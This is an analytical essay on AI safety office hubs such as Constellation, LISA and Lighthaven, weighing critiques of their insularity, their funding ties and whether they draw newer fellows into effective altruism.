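Redwood Research was running Constellation when *Critiques of Redwood Research* appeared on the EA Forum in 2023. The anonymous authors, who called themselves Omega, complained that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, communicated too little with the wider machine learning community, produced underwhelming research and had problems with its work culture. They also suspected that conflicts of interest had helped a relatively immature organisation get a lot of money from Open Philanthropy. They said that many of the funder's staff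 worked at Constellation and that Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

The complaint about Redwood's communication is the most relevant to shared offices. Researchers who can get quick comments from twenty colleagues down the corridor have less need to present their work to strangers. But Redwood could have neglected the wider field in a private office too, and the critics did not show that Constellation was the cause. They left their criticism of Constellation for a later post, so the critique of Redwood is limited evidence about how the hub affected anyone's opinions.

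Nate Thomas, who then ran Constellation, responded in a comment, and Redwood had a form for anonymous feedback. Another reply, *Against anonymous hit pieces*, objected to the critics' methods. Its author accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowers and very sensitive subjects, but thought people accused of bad research or a bad culture should normally be able to face their accusers. The author was especially worried about suggestions that an organisation should stop hiring and raising money until it had answered anonymous critics, because anyone could abuse such a rule.

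This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the critics were wrong about Redwood. They may have stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers in a small field where funders and employers share an office, or because they wanted to avoid answering for their claims. Readers can judge only the claims they can check without knowing who wrote them, such as how much experience Redwood's staff had.

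Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, look more broadly at how ideas spread. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. The paper traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, then examines four ways the field develops and passes on its ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

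Shared offices are not on this list. If the four channels are enough to spread a common outlook, many fellows will have acquired it before they enter a hub. Two people who have never met can get the same career advice and read the same forecasts, then arrive in Berkeley with the same opinions. Researchers who surveyed fellows on their last day would find this agreement and could easily attribute it to the building. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to describe AI safety in depth rather than compare it with parallel communities, so their study can't show whether the field is more uniform than others.

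Hubs could still strengthen an outlook that people bring with them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. One such strength is probably that university colleagues often work on unrelated problems and don't share one another's assumptions. An AI safety hub has fewer such people because it usually admits only those whose work is relevant to its mission.

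The hubs add some variety by hosting people from different disciplines. Constellation has hosted a mathematician from Cornell and a lawyer studying insurance, and LISA has housed a programme for researchers from biology and the social sciences. But these people can still agree about AI, particularly if the hub selected them partly for how they explained their plans to reduce its risks.

#### Disagreement inside the hubs

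People in the hubs disagree, sometimes in public and about important things. The clearest example is the Lightcone Offices, which Habryka and Pace closed largely because they had doubts about the community they were hosting. One long-standing member also objected to how much strategy and forecasting went on there.

Habryka's published doubts are weak evidence that newcomers felt free to disagree. He and Pace ran the offices and controlled who came in, so they risked much less than a fellow who needed a reference. Habryka also published his doubts only when he was closing the offices. The best evidence would be a fellow who openly rejected a mentor's main assumptions and still got a job through the hub. Such fellows may well exist, but testimonials rarely mention this kind of disagreement.

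Fellows at a hub may have lively arguments about strategy but hear very little from people who think current AI systems are a dead end, or that discrimination by existing systems deserves more attention than extinction. At LISA's event on what AI safety should achieve before 2027, for example, the speakers could argue about priorities without questioning whether the work was urgent.

This could make a hub less useful even for members who are right about the main risks. Among the startups, people learned most from neighbours who were unlike them. In Paris, new neighbours produced more highly cited papers together when they came from distant fields. Roche and colleagues also found that startups with moderately varied neighbours were the most likely to raise money, provided they attended the lunches, though this result is only a correlation. Together with Lane and colleagues' finding that people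 need some common interests, it suggests that a hub should look for members who can understand each other's work but don't all start from the same beliefs.

### People outside the building

The same things that help fellows in a hub can put others at a disadvantage. Someone who can't move to Berkeley because of a visa, a partner's job or a sick parent misses the conversations where people hear about vacancies and test grant ideas. They may be a better researcher than the fellow who gets the job, but nobody in the building has seen them work.

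Hubs can also take members' attention away from colleagues elsewhere. During the moves in Paris, among partners on the campus, the share from labs in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the share from labs in other buildings fell by 3.7 points. Overall, a smaller share of partners came from other labs, and labs did more of their research internally. Catalini thinks they may have turned inward because the moves gave them less suitable neighbours than they would have chosen, which should be less of a problem in a hub that picks its members carefully. But even with good neighbours, some of the time researchers spend with people nearby would otherwise have gone to people further away.

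The field also loses some independent judgment when researchers must move to Berkeley to be heard. A researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo who has estimated AI risk alone is a more independent source than another member of a Berkeley lunch group. People who stay away also find it easier to question a popular research agenda, although they may not know about recent work that answers their objections.

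Short visits could give researchers some of the benefits of a shared office without a long move. A researcher with a family might manage two weeks in Berkeley each year but not five months. The Harvard experiment suggests that even 90 minutes of well-prepared meetings can start new projects, and Clancy's argument suggests that people can continue many of them remotely. However, the Harvard participants all worked in the same area and could easily meet again, so the result may not fully apply to visitors. FAR Labs lets visitors work there free for up to four weeks, which may be enough to make useful contacts if someone at the hub arranges introductions before they arrive.

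Visits help less with references, because a mentor who has met someone twice can't vouch for them as confidently as for a fellow they have seen every week. Employers could compensate by giving all applicants the same paid trial task and marking the results without seeing names. A remote fellowship with regular supervision would also give outsiders a mentor who knows their work well, though remote MATS fellows made fewer contacts than the others.

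## Whether the hubs tie newer fellows to effective altruism

A fellow can leave a hub with new friends and a higher estimate of AI risk without feeling any attachment to effective altruism (EA). AI safety now attracts people who have never given much thought to charity, so claims of attachment need separate evidence. A fellow may be tied to the movement through an EA-linked donor who pays for their desk, through people at nearby desks who have worked for EA organisations, or by going to EA events or calling themselves an effective altruist. Writers on the hubs often infer what fellows believe from evidence about donors.

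### Three views of the hubs

Critics of the movement see the hubs as EA institutions that shape the people who pass through. Xataka, relaying the Wall Street Journal's September 2026 report, describes Constellation as the headquarters of the people who talk most about an AI apocalypse, and says it came out of the effective altruism and rationalism subculture.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, had made a much broader claim in November 2025, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires was manufacturing public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a few EA donors. Someone who accepts this account will probably see a fellowship as a recruiting tool.

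The hubs' managers describe their work in ordinary professional terms. Constellation's *Network & Research* says the institute brings experts together to speed up AI safety research. On this view, the hubs are infrastructure for a field whose main funder happens to have roots in effective altruism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes a middle position, separating AI safety from effective altruism but calling the two "deeply entangled" because effective altruism supplied much of the field's early talent and money.

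A third view is that the hubs now dilute EA, because AI companies and training programmes send in people with no background in it. Habryka and Pace came closest to this view when they remarked on the professional surroundings and career-minded newcomers at the Lightcone Offices. They wrote before Anthropic and OpenAI had any fellows at Constellation, so the argument has since become stronger.

These views are easier to reconcile than they look. A hub could live on EA money, run professional programmes and host many fellows who don't care about the movement, and all three would then be partly right. The main hubs do in fact combine these features in different ways:

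| Hub | Main sources of money | A link to EA | How people get in | Cohorts hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices (closed 2023) | Open Philanthropy, FTX Future Fund | Existed partly to support the EA community | Invitation, often based on standing among effective altruists | SERI MATS |
| Constellation | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Interim chief executive used to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism | Fit and theory of change | Astra, Visiting Fellowship, Generator, Anthropic, OpenAI |
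| LISA | Open Philanthropy | One trustee used to run an EA student group | Mission, research competence and cultural fit | MATS extension, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Pivotal |
| Lighthaven | Customers, Jaan Tallinn, other private donors | Received an EA Infrastructure Fund grant through Lightcone | Open to paying customers, with discounts for some | MATS, Inkhaven |
| FAR Labs | Members' dues, Open Philanthropy | Same main donor as Constellation and LISA | Work on AI safety, with priority for organisations | Mostly visitors rather than cohorts |
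| Mox | Manifund, fees, private donors | Calls itself San Francisco's primary EA community space | Fit, or through a partner organisation | FLF, PIBBSS, Seldon, Frame |

Mox is the most open about being part of effective altruism (EA), yet it doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its funders. Constellation has received far more money from that funder and presents itself as a research centre. With only six offices, this could be chance, but it is a reason not to judge a hub's commitment to EA by its main donor.

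### Money

Funding is the easiest tie to prove, since funders publish their grants. It gives donors a lot of influence over which hubs exist and how many fellows they can take.

Fellows would become effective altruists through a hub only if it encouraged an attachment to the movement, deliberately or not, and they responded. Coefficient Giving could pay for a hub just because it wants more research on AI, and a fellow busy with a paper may never find out who funds the place. Patients in a hospital ward built by nuns don't become Catholics as a result. Fellows stay longer than most patients and often need a job at the end, so the donor's opinions could matter more to them, but the evidence for that would have to come from what they think and do.

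Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, has published a long complaint about how insular the field is. This is a small test of how a donor's money affects opinions. A critic could reply that the article still treats extinction as a serious risk. That seems fair, and it suggests that a funder can support a lot of disagreement, but little of it about the funder's own basic assumptions.

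Sacks's argument has the same weakness on a larger scale. Weiss-Blatt may well be right about who funds these groups, but that doesn't show that the groups created the public's distrust. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. If EA donors had manufactured the distrust, people would presumably have worried most about the donors' main concern. Fear of losing control of AI did spread the following autumn, but by then people had the Hugging Face attack to worry about.

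By then, the argument had become part of national politics. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the safety movement's most influential donors, were also early investors in Anthropic. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of the president accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour the company. Two of the hubs' most important donors have had a financial interest in a company that recruits hub fellows. Fellows should know this, but the investments are evidence of a conflict of interest, not of loyalty to EA.

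### Past jobs, forum accounts and friends

Personal ties are a more plausible way to influence fellows. Astra's mentors from Coefficient Giving have many chances to talk about effective altruism, though they may spend their meetings with fellows on the fellows' projects.

The press has mostly studied the personal ties of more senior people. According to Xataka's summary of the Journal report, many of Anthropic's founders and first employees developed in the environment around Constellation. The office itself is unlikely to have had much to do with this, because seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and the earliest record of Constellation as an open office is from the summer of 2022. The older community is a much better explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of the company's early employees came from AI safety and many from effective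 altruism.

ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* ("Even the developers are afraid") also relays a Journal investigation. It reports that EA shaped Anthropic's safety culture so strongly that some early employees looked into buying remote land in the United States as a refuge. This is striking evidence of how worried they were. But neither summary says anything about fellows, and people who helped start a company in 2021 are a poor guide to someone who takes a five-month placement in 2026.

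#### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review, a student publication, went much further in autumn 2026. It accused effective altruists of using the Hugging Face attack, an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. It linked the people involved to EA by citing their past jobs, EA Forum accounts, employers' donors, political donations, and personal relationships.

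Some of these links are much better evidence than others. The Review reports that Beth Barnes, who runs METR, founded a student effective altruism society in 2015. If so, she almost certainly supported the movement at the time, though her views may have changed since. An EA Forum account is much weaker evidence, because critics of EA organisations post there too, as the anonymous critics of Redwood did. The source of an employer's funding is weaker still, since an employee may have had no say in it.

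Political donations can also be misleading. The Review ties Steven Adler, who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, to Anthropic partly because he gave to a political group that gets most of its money from an organisation Anthropic funds. In November, Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". So he had given to the same cause as Anthropic without being its ally.

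The method also produces many false alarms in a small field with one dominant donor. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people in AI safety have at least one such link to EA, whether or not they are part of any plan. An investigator who picked five of them at random would find links for all five 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). To show coordination, the Review would need evidence that its subjects agreed on something beforehand.

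The Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, and three accounts shared the announcement within 15 minutes, although his account was new and had no followers. He had clearly prepared the publicity, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* gives an ordinary explanation. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they spread his message. Some of those people work for groups with EA-connected funders, but a shared interest in publicising a resignation is enough to explain the timing.

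The Review doesn't mention any hub, but it names Redwood Research, which used to run Constellation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked with two Astra fellows on AI 2027. Extending its chain of associations to everyone who has had a desk at Constellation would make the conclusion less reliable with each extra step.

### Events and referrals

Many people hear about the hubs through effective altruism or the rationalist community. *Open Thread 406* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, mentioned several full-time jobs at Constellation. Students can encounter effective altruism's ideas even earlier. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature on young effective altruists who want to save humanity from AI, opens at a meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived EA club.

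The European Summer Program on Rationality takes mathematically gifted teenagers and pays all their expenses. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $5.5 million by early 2023. Someone who went to such a camp at 17 and to Constellation at 24 may have strong ties to the movement, but the office would not deserve most of the credit for them.

Referrals like these bring people from the movement to the hubs, so they are mostly evidence of a selection effect. A socialisation effect would require people to go from the hubs to the movement. LISA's events around EA Global and MATS fellows' trips to the same conference are examples, although fellows may go there to find a job. Anthropic sent three recruiters to an EA conference in early 2026, presumably to hire attendees.

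The effective altruism opportunities board lists Constellation's Astra Fellowship as a possible way to become more involved in the movement. Its 2026 entry for the fellowship gives four "routes to impact": "Direct/increased engagement with EA", direct work on an important cause, building skills, and meeting people who work on AI governance.

The label's value as evidence depends on who chose it and why. The entry has a note that AI wrote its description and a request to report mistakes, but it doesn't identify who chose the labels. It may have been Constellation, an editor, or the software that wrote the description. Even a careful editor could have meant only that fellows will meet other effective altruists at work. The label is a prediction about fellows that someone could have made without asking any of them.

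### Gleiberman's account of the movement

Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist, has studied how effective altruism draws people in. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) uses the movement's own writing as evidence. She followed its websites and forums for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. The EA Forum supplied 849 and LessWrong 242.

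She argues that the movement's public side is about global poverty, while its core cares most about AI and other existential risks. Phrases such as "doing good" apply to both, so a newcomer can start by donating to a malaria charity and gradually move to the core without noticing the change. The Centre for Effective Altruism itself used the image of a funnel, which many people enter with a casual interest. Some leave along the way, and a few reach the bottom, where they choose their careers to fit the movement's priorities.

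Her texts are good evidence that some people moved in this direction. The movement's 2017 survey report found that newcomers tended to start with poverty and later find AI more appealing. One member wrote that it took them several years to be persuaded about existential risk, but they never felt duped. Others complained of a bait and switch. Jan Kulveit, who later ran the summer programme for teenagers, wrote in 2018 that the difference between the movement's public material and its core reminded him, with some exaggeration, of a conspiracy or a church.

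Gleiberman concludes that people who go deeper into effective altruism are being indoctrinated. That is hard to establish from forum posts, because someone who had read the arguments and found them convincing would write much the same thing. People who lost interest also have less reason to keep posting. She avoided interviews because the movement coaches its members on how to talk to outsiders and she expected guarded answers. That was reasonable, but it meant she couldn't ask people what had changed their minds.

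The funnel she describes also ends roughly where a fellowship begins. In her account, poverty is the bait and concern about AI comes later, whereas most fellows have already decided that AI is dangerous enough to work on. To bring them into effective altruism, a hub would have to lead them from AI to the rest of the movement, such as its conferences, its habit of comparing causes or its norms about giving. This may happen, but her evidence is about people who moved in the opposite direction. Most of her material also dates from 2006 to 2022, before the first Astra cohort arrived.

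In *Effective Altruism* (2023), a draft chapter from the same project, Gleiberman calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. She traces the change of emphasis to the early 2000s. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his allies to stress safety and fairness if they wanted public support. A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that preventing extinction mattered even more than colonising space quickly, because so many future lives were at stake.

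This history helps explain why AI safety and effective altruism share so many ideas and donors, but it is less useful for understanding a particular fellow. Someone at LISA can study whether AI models deceive their users without having any opinion on space colonies or having heard of Hughes. An argument's origin also doesn't settle whether it is right.

### What fellows call themselves

Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent the summer of 2024 at Lighthaven as a MATS fellow, is an unusually well-documented case because reporters wrote about her both before and after her stay. In The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025), she describes the campus as "mythic" and remembers its roses, stone cherubs and a locked door with Yudkowsky's name on it. Her description could suggest that Lighthaven had won her over.

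But Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (2023) had described her path into the community more than a year before that summer. She read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, became interested in rationalism and then effective altruism, and moved to the Bay Area soon after graduating in 2019. The tie was about ten years old when she arrived at Lighthaven, so the summer may have strengthened it but didn't create it. She also said that scientists who were not rationalists found the work compelling, so her cohort probably included people without her background.

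People can worry about AI without being effective altruists, so affiliation has to be asked about separately. At a picnic in San Francisco in autumn 2026, Marketplace met Elliot Callender, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, and Skye Gunasekaran, who thought hacking and weapons were reason enough to slow down, without invoking the end of the world. They agreed that action was needed but disagreed about almost everything else.

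People can also have close ties to the movement and reject the name. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that Dario Amodei found effective altruism through GiveWell. He and his sister Daniela shared a house with GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, whom she later married, and both siblings have pledged to give away most of their founding shares. Dario says he doesn't consider himself an effective altruist, and Daniela doesn't identify with the term either. Their Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann wrote a post in 2019 explaining why he did identify as an effective altruist.

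Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction made the name "effective altruist" embarrassing, so a fall in the number of people who use it could reflect a change in vocabulary more than in belief. A useful survey would therefore ask fellows about their behavior as well as what they call themselves, such as whether they go to EA conferences, donate a fixed share of their income, or choose between causes by comparing how much good each would do.

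EA's 2017 survey covered participants in the movement, so it can't show how many AI safety fellows belong to it. A later survey mentioned by Transformer asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, and being too insular was one of the most common answers. Their answers help show what worries senior people, but 17 experts can't represent hundreds of newcomers. MATS could easily add two or three questions about EA to its existing before-and-after surveys.

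### How the same result can have different causes

The following example uses invented numbers. Three programmes at a hub each have 100 fellows, and all of them answer a survey on their last day. In each programme, 60 fellows call themselves effective altruists:

| Invented figures | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists on arrival | 60 | 30 | 75 |
| Fellows who take up the label | 5 | 35 | 0 |
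| Fellows who drop the label | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Effective altruists on the last day | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Programme A recruited people who were already effective altruists, and the stay made no overall difference. In programme B, the number of effective altruists doubled. In programme C, some fellows lost interest in the movement after seeing it up close. The last row of the table alone does not show these differences.

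Even programme B may not have caused the whole increase. If the share among applicants who narrowly missed a place rose from 30% to 45% over the same months, we could reasonably credit the programme with only about 15 points of its 30-point increase.

A survey of former fellows would have another problem, because people who still feel close to effective altruism are more likely to answer. Suppose 50 of 100 former fellows are effective altruists. If 45 of them reply but only 25 of the others do, 64% of respondents will be effective altruists, and the hub will look more tied to the movement than it is.

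### Anthropic's fellows and its employees' donations

Fellowships funded by AI companies should weaken fellows' financial ties to effective altruism (EA), since their stipends no longer come from EA-linked foundations. They may also bring in people who applied because they wanted to work at Anthropic or OpenAI. This supports the view that hubs are diluting EA, although the share of effective altruists can fall without their number falling.

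Suppose a hub has 100 people, 60 of them effective altruists (these numbers are invented). A company then sends 50 fellows, ten of them effective altruists. The effective altruists' share falls from 60% to 47%, although their number rises from 60 to 70. If another ten of the new fellows join the movement during their stay, the share is still only 53%, so the hub would have recruited people to effective altruism even though the movement's share of the hub fell.

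Anthropic is also an odd choice of company for weakening fellows' ties to effective altruism. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 of its employees registered for that EA conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, and even if it had half as many at the time of the conference, only a little over 1% of them had registered. A fellow could easily get a mentor at Anthropic who has no interest in the movement.

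The founders' money could matter more than the fellows' opinions. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer estimated the pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Anthropic went public in November, and by the end of that week, Freedom Bunker reports, Dario and Daniela Amodei's pledges were each worth more than $17 billion.

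One thousandth of the February estimate would be $37.8 million, more than all the known grants from Open Philanthropy to Constellation and LISA. But the hubs might not get any of this money. The share price could fall, the founders could take decades to give the money away, or they could prefer to fund global health, as many effective altruists do.

New donors would make the hubs less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but probably no less dependent on effective altruism. Transformer expects the movement to have an outsized influence on where Anthropic's employees give. Coefficient Giving also now invites gifts from donors who can spend more than $250,000 a year, so some of the new money may go through the same grantmakers, in which case the hubs would gain donors without having to satisfy anyone new.

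The donations would also create a tie to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works there, has written that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Several such nonprofits have staff or mentors at the hubs. An EA Forum commenter predicted that donors from the industry would avoid groups that threaten it. If that happened, fellows looking for work after a placement could find more openings at organisations Anthropic's employees like and fewer at those that want to stop the company.

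Some people in AI safety already oppose Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Coxon had spent part of his youth among London's rationalists, so his intellectual background overlaps with that of the founders he was protesting against. A fellow who accepts the whole case for effective altruism could join either the protesters or Anthropic. For someone choosing a first job at a hub, a donor's position on Anthropic may soon matter more than whether the donor is an effective altruist.
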